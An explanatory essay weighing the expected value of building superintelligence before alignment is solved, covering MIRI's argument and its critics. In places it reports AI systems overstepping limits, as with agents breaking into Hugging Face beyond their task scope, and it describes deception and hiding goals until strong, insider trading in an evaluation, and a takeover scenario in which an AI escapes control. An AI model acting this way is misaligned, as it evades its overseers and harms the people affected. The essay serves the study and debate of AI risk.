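# The expected value of building superintelligence before the alignment problem is solved

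## Background: superintelligence, alignment and expected value

Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but many leading AI companies aim to do so within the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people would want it to pursue. Developers have partly succeeded at this with present systems, but they do not know whether their methods would work on a superintelligence. Some people conclude that building one now would end in disaster. Others think a good outcome is likely or valuable enough to justify a large risk. The usual way to compare such positions is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

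Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how capable an AI must be to qualify. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the opening essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, defines it as an AI that is much better than any human expert at basically any cognitive task where such superiority is possible (it isn't in tic-tac-toe). An AI can meet this definition without being the most powerful one possible. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), define it as an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. An AI could do great good or harm before it met either definition. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that an AI only has to surpass enough human abilities to become very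 useful or very dangerous, and can do so while remaining worse than people at others.

Pachocki describes alignment as getting the AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He divides it into goal alignment, which is whether the AI tries to accomplish the task it is given, and value alignment, which is whether it holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar. In his account, the difficulty is generalization, because as an AI becomes more capable, it meets situations further outside the range it was trained on, where developers cannot be sure how it will act.

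A misaligned AI pursues goals that conflict with what people would want. In a small example from 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes a record in which one agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope of its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

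The large-scale version of this is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), uses the term for scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Carlsmith uses it more narrowly, for AIs seizing power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended, until those AIs are the dominant actors on the planet and humans are "sidelined, or dead". No single AI has to plan this, and the AIs may keep fighting one another. He does not count people voluntarily handing power to AIs as loss of control, though he thinks it could still turn out badly.

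Existential catastrophe means human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains why the definition should not rest on extinction alone. Humanity must die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so at most *premature* extinction is a catastrophe. Some futures in which humans survive also look about as bad as extinction, such as one where a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to keep the whole world permanently in misery. Greaves adds that the replacement of humans by other beings, including artificial ones, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter.

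Loss of control and existential catastrophe can therefore each occur without the other. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI could cause a catastrophe without any loss of control, and a world that had lost control to AIs might, with luck, still contain much of value.

### What it would mean to solve alignment

Carlsmith defines a solution to the alignment problem using two goals. The first is safety, which means avoiding a loss of control. The second is gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases or much faster science. People solve the problem when they achieve both goals and, along the way, build superintelligent agents (roughly, AIs that make and carry out plans towards long-term objectives) and become able to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely. A solution does not rule out other catastrophes, such as those people cause by misusing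 an obedient AI. Carlsmith also allows that people could stay safe, and even get the benefits, without solving alignment in this sense.

The definition asks for less than it may seem to. It requires access to the benefits, so a society that could use superintelligence to cure cancer and neglects to do so has still solved alignment, and so has a tyranny that uses the technology for its own ends. It requires that an AI perform as well as it would if it were trying its best at the task in the desired way, and leaves open how far good behaviour comes from the AI's motives and how far from limits on what it is able to do. Carlsmith also sets aside several stricter standards:

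- that the builders could go on safely to the most powerful AI possible;
- that a careful developer could keep pace with extremely reckless ones;
- that no loss of control ever follows, or even that none follows in the next few decades;
- that the AI fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection.

One company could thus solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense after a rival's system had already gone rogue. Solving alignment lowers the risk of catastrophe, perhaps by a great deal, but does not eliminate it.

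Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, objects to MIRI's demand that all AI development stop until alignment is solved, because he doubts that it can be solved once and for all. He argues that human values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI. Results in computer science also rule out a general procedure for certifying that a sufficiently complex system will meet a given standard in every situation. And AIs that are each well aligned may still do harm together, as firms or drivers can.

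These objections apply most strongly to the stricter standards. The certification results concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that particular restricted systems may be verifiable. Carlsmith's definition requires neither a certificate nor permanence, so it largely withstands the objections. Developers would still have to judge without a proof whether they had solved alignment, and they could be wrong. Even after a solution, any estimate of the risk should also include the harm that many aligned systems might do in combination.

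### Unsolved today and unsolved at launch

Few people working on alignment say they have solved it. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. His colleague Jan Leike explained why in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, published early in 2026, saying that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman. The same article reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough, but that is still a forecast about how those strategies will work on systems that do not exist yet.

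Much of the argument about expected value depends on whether alignment will still be unsolved *at launch*, when a superintelligence first goes into operation. Bensinger and colleagues write that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding and methods. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) holds that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". The company is still working towards such systems, which is consistent with that position if it expects to solve alignment on the way, or would stop short if it failed.

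The time left before superintelligence is launched depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design and build more capable AI with little human involvement. Some people hope that AI systems doing this research would make the breakthrough in alignment. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear other abilities would improve faster than alignment. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI says that AI already speeds up parts of the research, but that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

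### The three-outcome calculation

An estimate of the chance of extinction is not enough to decide whether to build superintelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the standard identity from risk analysis, in which the expected loss from an event equals its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. The identity does not provide either number, and the decision also requires values for the outcome if things go well and the outcome if nobody builds superintelligence.

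The simplest model that includes all of this has three outcomes. Let G be the value of the future if people build superintelligence and it goes well, and B the value if they build it and it ends in catastrophe. Let S be the value of the baseline, which is what would happen if they did not build it now. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if they build. The expected value of building is then

(1 − p) × G + p × B

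which is the same as G − p × (G − B). In words, building is worth the good outcome, less the chance of losing the whole distance between the good outcome and the bad one. Building beats the baseline when G − p × (G − B) is greater than S. Provided that G is greater than B, this rearranges to

p < (G − S) / (G − B)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which building and the baseline have equal expected value. Building has the higher expected value if and only if the probability of catastrophe is below this level.

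Suppose that the good outcome is worth 100, the baseline 10 and the catastrophe 0. The break-even risk is then (100 − 10) / (100 − 0), or 90%. If the catastrophe is as bad as the good outcome is good, B is −100 and the break-even risk is 90/200, or 45%. If B stays at 0 but the baseline is worth 60, because the world would do fairly well without superintelligence, the break-even risk is 40%. The table also gives the expected value of building in each case if the risk of catastrophe were 50%.

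| G | S | B | Break-even risk | Value of building at 50% risk | Better choice at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 50 | Build |
| 100 | 10 | −100 | 45% | 0 | Baseline |
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 50 | Baseline |

People who disagree about whether to build superintelligence may disagree about any of four inputs: the probability of catastrophe p, the value of success G, the badness of failure B, or the prospects of the baseline S. Even if they agree that p is one half, they can reach different conclusions because they differ on the other three. Someone who says that no good can come of building may mean that p is close to 1 or that even the good outcome would be no better than the baseline, and these two claims require different evidence.

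In the bottom row of the table, building has a positive expected value of 50 but is still the worse choice, because the baseline is worth 60. Building is the better choice only if its expected value exceeds the baseline's. The break-even risk depends only on where S lies between B and G, so doubling all three values, or adding 1,000 to each, doesn't change it. Using the formula therefore requires saying how the three futures compare, but not putting an absolute value on humanity's future.

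Each letter stands for an average over many possible futures. G includes disappointing successes as well as splendid ones. B includes everything from painless extinction to lasting misery, and is negative if the average catastrophe is worse than no future at all. S is uncertain too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to comparing building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, because people who decline to build it are not safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and humanity faces some background risk, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence. Bostrom prefers the analogy of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. He also grants that a single launch date is a simplification, since superintelligence may arrive through many small advances and deployments.

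Under the formula, the verdict can also depend on whether alignment is unsolved today or still unsolved at launch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a development programme starting today has a 60% chance of solving alignment before launch, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it succeeds and 80% if it does not, and that it will launch either way. The overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 80%, or 35%. With the values in the bottom row of the table, this is just under the break-even risk of 40%, while the 80% risk of launching a superintelligence known to be unaligned is far above it. A programme that could and would stop if alignment remained unsolved would do better than either. This simple model leaves out, among other things, the value of waiting to learn more and risk aversion, since it treats a gamble as exactly as good as its average result.

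### Whose interests count

The values of G, B and S depend on whose interests they measure. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist later. Bostrom's simplest model takes the person-affecting view and measures value in years of life. The average person gets about 40 more years without superintelligence (S), about 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds and medicine can keep the risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old (G), and none if everyone dies immediately (B). The break-even risk is then about 97%. On an impersonal view, S also includes the lives of all the generations who would exist if humanity carried on without superintelligence, or built it later and more safely. This can raise S close to G and make the break-even risk much lower. Greaves observes that premature extinction is naturally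 an enormous loss if the value of the future is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, but that it is less clear what a person-affecting view implies about extinction beyond the harm to those alive when it happens.

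## The argument that building it now brings nothing good

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, think that p is close to 1 for any superintelligence that people build soon. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally, provided that the builders use anything remotely like current techniques and understanding. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky answers readers who think the benefits are worth the risk. He writes that if people rush to collect the benefits, "we get nothing, and worse than nothing".

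Neither author opposes superintelligence as such. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, and in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, also from the supplement, they write that humanity should build superintelligence someday. They object to building it before anyone knows how to align it. Their argument has four premises, each of which bears on one term of the formula:

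1. A superintelligence built before anyone has solved alignment will have goals that conflict with ours. This raises p.
2. It will be able to prevail over people who resist it. This also raises p.
3. The future it makes will be worth nothing, or less than nothing. This sets B at or below zero.
4. People can still have the benefits later, by a safer path. This raises S.

Nothing in the argument lowers G, the value of success.

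### Why its goals would not be ours

In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues count an AI as having a goal if it persistently acts to bring about a particular long-term result, whether or not it feels anything. The chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning in this sense, since it keeps adjusting its tactics to its opponent's moves. They expect a superintelligence to have goals because completing a long task despite unexpected obstacles is practically the same as pursuing a goal, and because the leading companies are deliberately building AIs that can complete such tasks.

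Developers do not write these goals into the system. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the AI's outputs score well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the AI will aim at in a new situation. Bensinger and colleagues separate two difficulties. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to carry out. Inner alignment is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. They think inner alignment is the more basic problem, because a badly chosen goal only becomes a danger once developers can instil the goal they choose.

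The argument's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it gave them desires such as a taste for sugar and fat rather than the goal of passing on genes. That taste helped them pass on their genes well enough until people invented junk food. Training would similarly leave an AI with a stand-in for the intended goal, and once the AI had new options, pursuing the stand-in would no longer achieve the intended goal.

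Testing would not reliably reveal this. Watching a candidate for high office play a board game does not show whether the candidate would abuse power. An AI that has other goals, but knows it is too weak to get its way, has a reason to behave well until it is stronger. The first real test would therefore come when the AI could already get its way, and failure then could be fatal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains an AI to produce outputs people rate highly, also stops working once the raters can no longer follow the AI's plans.

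*Are you just pessimistic?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a good future for humans is a narrow target, so our ignorance about the future doesn't make the odds even. It compares such a future to a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. A writer could invent hundreds of stories that end that way, but the outcome would still be very unlikely unless something powerful was aiming at it. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* argues that free and healthy people are almost never the most efficient means to an end, so an AI would keep them that way only if it cared about them.

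The whale argument is weaker on its own than it looks. Developers do not draw an AI's goals at random, and with enough control over training they could easily produce the goals they want, even if those are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. The argument therefore depends on the earlier claim that training gives developers very little control over which goals the system ends up with.

### Why people would lose

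Bensinger and colleagues expect an AI with different goals to come into conflict with humans, although people with different goals often live together peacefully. The AI need not be hostile for this to happen, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody around who can switch the AI off or change its aims. Humans might also threaten it by building a second superintelligence to compete with it. Even an AI that did not see people as a threat could kill them by accident, if its industry grew so fast that the waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

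Some optimists reply that, by the economic principle of comparative advantage, a stronger party can still gain from trading with a weaker one. Bensinger and colleagues answer that this fails when the stronger party has more to gain by taking over. People stopped trading with horses once they had cars. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* adds an example from chess, where a team of a human and an AI now plays worse than the AI alone.

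To judge whether the AI would win, Bensinger and colleagues suggest picturing it as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, getting through about two hundred years of thinking each week. They grant that experiments would not speed up to match. But they expect the AI to do as much as it can by planning and simulation before an expensive test, as designers of space probes do, and to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes that make experiments quick. It could also hide its abilities and prepare several attempts at once, only one of which would have to succeed.

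Let m be the probability that a superintelligence built now would have goals that conflict with ours, and w the probability that it would prevail if its goals did conflict. The chance of catastrophe by this route is m × w. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90% unless governments act soon and aggressively. If m and w are equal, each has to be about 95% for their product to reach 90%, and higher still to allow for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence. Someone can find both premises likely and still end up far below MIRI's figure, since the product is 64% if m and w are both 80%, and 49% if they are both 70%.

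### Why the future would be worth nothing

Human extinction alone does not determine the value of B, because the AI or its creations might go on to enjoy the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and want nothing that humans want, but they do not expect such minds to flourish. In *Losing the Future*, also from the supplement, they fear a region of space ten thousand light years in radius where machinery encloses every star to harvest its energy "and nobody and nothing is happy about this".

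Their reason is that a superintelligence could probably pursue its goals without being conscious, much as the chess computer Deep Blue played well without enjoying it. If consciousness is not the most efficient way to get something done, it will be common in the far future only if something powerful values it for its own sake. They say they are unsure, but if forced to name a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence ends up valuing consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it values happy consciousness lower still.

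It is harder to say whether B is below zero. Soares tells a parable in which an AI spreads out at close to the speed of light and burns young alien civilizations along with ours, which would make the catastrophe worse than an empty Earth alone. But the authors do not think efficient planning requires pleasure or pain, which implies that suffering would be rare as well as happiness. The value of their typical misaligned future is therefore close to zero.

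Some people would put B above zero. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine galaxies filled with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, and they call this dystopian because it has no variety and no one who cares about anyone else. A person who thinks pleasure is all that matters might call it a triumph. Suppose, with invented figures, that a misaligned AI has a 20% chance of making such a future and that it is worth 100. B is then 20 instead of 0. How bad losing control would be depends partly on what makes a life good, which no research on AI will settle.

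### What waiting would keep

Several of Yudkowsky and Soares's views raise S. Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. He argues that while superintelligence is delayed, ordinary medical research can continue with help from narrow AI systems, and people who would otherwise die too soon could have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He adds that a rogue superintelligence would kill the same people anyway. He and Soares also think humanity is broadly on a good path. They say they are somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios, and they expect, though not with certainty, a wonderful future if humanity avoids wiping itself out.

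The baseline is this good only if the world waits. Bensinger and colleagues want an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over the means of building it. As a start, they propose an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical arrangements needed to shut down the most advanced AI projects, with the relevant hardware tracked and confined to monitored sites. They think alignment could easily take several generations of researchers, and that the world is extremely unlikely to have that long. They also do not trust a well-funded crash programme to solve it faster, because too few people can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one.

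So S is high if a ban holds until someone solves alignment, and much lower if the ban collapses after ten years and the next builder knows little more than today's builders do. This premise is mostly about politics, while the others are about how AI works and what is valuable. The authors claim only that humanity is able to stop, not that it probably will.

### No return at all, or less than waiting

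"We get nothing" could mean that building a superintelligence now has no positive expected value, or only that its expected value is lower than that of waiting. The two claims need very different evidence.

Let zero be the value of a future with nothing good or bad in it, G the value of success, B the value of catastrophe, and p the probability of catastrophe. Building has no positive expected value if G − p × (G − B) is zero or less, which means that p is at least G / (G − B). If catastrophe is worth zero, that fraction is 1, so only certain disaster would make the attempt worthless. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If G is 100 and B is zero, even a 99.5% risk leaves an expected value of 0.5, and a 90% risk leaves 10. Someone who thinks success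 would be worth vastly more than 100 can get a very large expected value from the same small chance.

The claim is easier to establish if a catastrophe would be worse than nothing. If B is −10, building has no positive expected value once the risk reaches about 91%, and if B is −100, the threshold falls to 50%. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect emptiness rather than widespread misery, so the literal claim requires them to be nearly certain of catastrophe.

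The claim that waiting is better needs much less. Suppose again that catastrophe is worth zero, and that waiting has a probability q of leading eventually to a superintelligence as good as G, and otherwise to nothing. Ignoring the costs of delay, S is then q × G, and building now is better only if

1 − p > q

People should take whichever route is more likely to succeed. If building now carries a 90% risk of failure, waiting is better as long as its own chance of success is above 10%. If the risk is 50%, waiting needs a chance above 50%. Counting the years of benefits lost to delay would favour building now, while counting whatever good the world contains in the meantime would favour waiting.

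Yudkowsky and Soares recognize that their case does not depend on their own level of confidence. They write in a footnote that fifty-fifty odds would be "way more than sufficient" to justify an aggressive international response. This follows from the formula if waiting has a better than even chance of success, as their optimism about everything except AI would suggest. An objection that lowers p from 99% to 50% therefore defeats the claim that we get nothing, but it may leave the case for waiting intact.

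### Three unsettled questions

Kraus reviewed the book for Lawfare and concluded that its thesis remains unproven. He thinks the thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

To show that alignment is hard, the book compares it to space probes, where faults appear only after launch; nuclear reactors, where reactions outpace the operators; and computer security, where an adversary searches for every gap. Kraus replies that other comparisons are more comforting. Nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, while superintelligence would be developed from comparatively harmless chat assistants. Kraus adds that the analogy with natural selection is incomplete, because evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes.

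Kraus thinks perhaps the most important reason for optimism is that AI could speed up alignment research. The authors reply that AI might help people see problems without helping to fix them, and that an AI able to solve alignment on its own would already be too dangerous to trust. They also say that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds this last claim rather bold. He thinks it is hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to have useful ideas and aligned well enough not to kill anyone.

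The claim that people cannot recognize a correct solution is also a problem for the case for waiting. If it were permanently true, waiting would not help, because a later generation could not recognize one either. The claim must therefore be that people cannot recognize one *yet*. That is plausible, but then the prospects of waiting depend on people becoming better judges, not just on having more time.

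Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power, so a superintelligent AI would not necessarily win. In the book's story, an AI named Sable secretly copies itself out of its developer's control, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus finds several points in the story where Sable could be stopped. AI companies and biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could read everything a more powerful AI writes. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other capable AIs with reasons to oppose it.

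Yudkowsky and Soares respond that nobody would know how to steer those AIs either, so they might cooperate with each other and leave humans out. If so, w depends on m. A general failure of alignment would include the AIs meant to defend people, and if alignment is easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, those defenders would also be better. Anyone who revises one of these probabilities should probably revise the other in the same direction.

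Kraus asks how much the world will have changed by the time superintelligence arrives. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing, no government has meaningful rules for AI, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Kraus thinks these assumptions are unrealistic even today and would be less plausible still once AIs had reached Sable's level. Kraus expects visible disruption to alarm the public, and that alarm to lead to regulation. The authors reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim Kraus says would need its own book to assess.

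### Learning from weaker systems

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether experience with weaker AIs will carry over to stronger ones. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) think it will, and that Yudkowsky and Soares have built their theory so that such experience can't count against it. The three founded Mechanize, whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They want a theory that makes predictions about systems people can already study, and don't insist on seeing a murderous superintelligence before they will believe in one. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory only explains results afterwards.

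The book argues that friendly behaviour in present models counts for little because their developers trained them repeatedly until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this about anyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the AI, because people know a lot about colleagues and what usually happens when they bring in cookies, but nobody has a record of how AIs behave once they are able to take over.

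Their criticism of the evolution analogy is more damaging. Natural selection could shape a human mind only through the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think upbringing is a closer comparison. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too. If training works like this, developers have much more control over how an AI turns out than the whale argument assumes, and m could be far below 95%. They add that the misbehaviour the authors cite in current models looks human rather than alien. A reader of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum found this less reassuring, since a human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster just by being selfish.

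Barnett and colleagues also deny that there will be a single moment when everything has to work. They observe that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They argue that AIs will pass through a similar middle range, where people can see problems and correct them, as they have with successive language models.

Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated this with a story about raising unfriendly dragons. It hardly matters whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because once they are mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". A reply in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same point, that however gradual the progress, people have to apply lessons from failures they could survive to a situation where failure would kill them. That seems right, but it does not show that the lessons will fail.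 Gradual progress makes each step smaller, so success at one stage is better evidence about the next. The exception is an AI that behaves well because it cannot yet win, since its record would stay good until it changed course.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts this kind of reasoning more broadly. In a passage from his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that Häggström quotes in *Full speed ahead!*, he writes that people who do not build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong and how hard it is to predict AI behaviour from first principles. He thinks the pessimists tacitly assume an AI that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, which is not what developers see in practice.

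Yudkowsky's answer appears in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (thezvi), a response by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Yudkowsky says that an AI that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, leads to the same result as one that wants only paperclips, and that he uses the single goal because it is easier to explain. This addresses the number of goals but not the other half of Amodei's point, whether an AI will ruthlessly pick whatever action best achieves its goals. Mowshowitz expects the quirks of present models to fall away as they become more capable, but this is the kind of forecast that Amodei distrusts.

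Still, unpredictability does not make a good outcome more likely. Häggström, who has written about AI risk since his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, says that if Amodei's experience gives him reasons to think things will go better than the pessimists predict, he should explain them concretely. If theory is too weak to justify a 99% probability of catastrophe, it is also too weak to justify a 1% probability. Amodei does not claim otherwise, and describes the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability as "a recipe for existential danger".

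Amodei differs from Yudkowsky and Soares at least as much over the baseline. In Mowshowitz's summary of the essay, Amodei holds that others will go ahead regardless. If he is right, when one developer stops, someone else will launch a superintelligence, perhaps with less care, and the world won't wait for a solution. S would then be low, and the case for waiting could fail even if the rest of the argument were true.

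## Whether a good outcome requires solving alignment first

In a statement that Großmann quotes, MIRI wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Others have suggested ways to get a good outcome without waiting for a solution. Ordinary training might happen to give a superintelligence good values, or imperfect methods and some caution might be enough. Weaker AIs might finish the alignment research. Narrower systems might provide the benefits instead. A misaligned superintelligence might also spare people or trade with them.

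Some of these proposals are compatible with MIRI's view. To contradict the claim that alignment must be solved first, a proposal must lead to a good future in which superintelligence went into operation before anyone had solved alignment.

Carlsmith's definition of a solution does not require anyone to know beforehand that it will work, so a developer who launched a system without knowing whether it was safe and got lucky would also have solved alignment. This makes the claim that a good outcome requires solving alignment first close to true by definition. The claim is more substantive if "unsolved at launch" means that nobody then has good grounds for expecting the system to be safe. A good outcome would not prove that alignment had been solved, since, as Großmann points out, a misaligned system may happen to do no harm.

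| Route to a good outcome | Does superintelligence exist? | Is alignment unsolved at launch? | Would success contradict the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training produces good values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Imperfect methods and caution are enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weaker AIs finish the research | Yes | No, they solve it late | No |
| Narrow or non-agentic systems provide the benefits | Mostly not | Mostly does not arise | Mostly not |
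| A misaligned superintelligence spares people | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people do well enough |

Carlsmith describes two alternatives to solving the alignment problem. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep control, but can safely use them only for limited tasks, such as mathematics, or in very restricted settings. In either case, people might still get the main benefits of superintelligence from other sources, and Carlsmith would call that a victory. He calls safety without those benefits a "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary. Only handling the problem meets the test in the table. Carlsmith observes that humanity is avoiding the problem now but is still in danger, so avoidance also has to last.

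### Good values from ordinary training

A language model first learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. To predict what people write, it has to learn a good deal about what they value. John Wentworth built on this idea in *Alignment By Default* (2020), arguing that any model that predicts the world well enough will contain a model of human values, because people are part of the world. The hard part is getting the AI to act on those values, since it could know them without adopting them. Wentworth put the chance of alignment by default at about 10%.

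In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso is much more confident. He thinks models learn good and bad from pretraining, and that further training easily draws them towards the good. One of his examples is an experiment by the testing organization Apollo Research, in which a model playing a stock trader under pressure made an illegal trade on inside information. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model was guessing what its managers wanted. The rate of such behaviour fell almost to 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose almost to 100% when they encouraged it.

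Even Hubinger, who is much more worried about future models, would find it a close call between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want.

MIRI objects that present AIs may behave well only because they are too weak to take over. Garriga-Alonso replies that they are also too weak to hide their plans. Developers can read the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and he says nobody has found one scheming to take over the world. He asks why they would start. One possible answer is that a takeover plan only becomes worth making when it might succeed. He also wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although the break-in was far from an attempt to take over the world.

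On one view, each aligned model will help train the next one. This would have to work very reliably. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing good values on, the chance of those values lasting through twenty generations would be about 82%. At 95% per generation, it would be about 36%. The odds improve if people can notice and repair a bad generation before it trains its successor.

Pachocki describes how both of the main methods for training good behaviour can fail. The first rewards the model for following written principles. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covered. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking other rules in the same spirit. The second method draws on the good behaviour the model absorbed from pretraining. If developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult goals,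 it can learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts to fit the goal.

The success of this route depends on whether values learned from human text will persist through the much heavier training on results that superintelligence may require. Großmann cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues that gives some reason to doubt that they will. As they trained a system harder on an imperfect measure of what they wanted, its true performance improved at first and then got worse.

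Some recent evidence also points the other way. Jan Leike of Anthropic writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the first models to receive heavy training of this kind worried him so much in 2025 that he wrote an internal memo about it. Later models had more of the same training and behaved better. But Anthropic achieved this improvement with training aimed at specific faults, and Leike adds that it would be pretty easy to make an equally capable evil version of Claude. This is evidence against the idea that models develop good values by themselves. It fits better with the view that they take on whatever values developers train into them, which is encouraging only if developers can continue to tell good behaviour from bad.

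### Imperfect methods and caution

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the phrase "success without dignity" to describe a good outcome that depends on luck but also takes some effort. He thought that even if the people working on AI risk gained no further influence and made no surprising discoveries, humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, because flawed safety measures might still work.

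In his scenario, developers first have to make AIs of roughly human ability safe. He thought this might be easy or extremely hard. It would help if an AI took its training to mean "do what my supervisor is hoping for" rather than "get the highest score by any means", and if supervisors approved each step of its work instead of rewarding only the final result, because an AI rewarded for results can benefit from deception along the way. Commercial pressure alone might lead companies to give more accurate feedback, or to provoke misbehaviour so that they could train it away.

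If this worked, safe AIs of about human ability could greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Karnofsky suggested that the safe AIs might then find a cheap method of alignment that also worked on stronger systems, demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments imposed strict controls, or become so good at repairing security flaws that even very capable AIs could do little damage.

Only part of this scenario contradicts MIRI's claim. If the safe AIs find a method that works on superintelligence, they have solved alignment before launch, and if governments prevent the launch, there is no superintelligence to align. The counterexample is the case where people build superintelligence with methods nobody fully trusts, and survive because their defences are good and the failures are small enough to repair.

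Karnofsky considered three objections. AI might go from human ability to far beyond it too quickly for the safe AIs to help. An AI might need ambitious goals of its own to reach human ability at all. A few dangerous AIs might be able to cause a catastrophe even if safe ones greatly outnumbered them. He thought each objection was less than 50% likely to be right, but the total risk could still be high. If each had an independent 40% chance of being right, and any one of them would be fatal, the chance of escaping all three would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

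One of the conditions he found reassuring no longer holds. The best models then had received a great deal of pretraining and very little training on results. He expected the balance to shift for the worse, towards training on results, and it did. Leike reports that developers have so far kept the consequences under control. However, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that more capable models have become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to make up for the higher stakes. For example, if a new model is half as likely to fail as the old one, but a failure would do four times as much damage, the expected damage has doubled.

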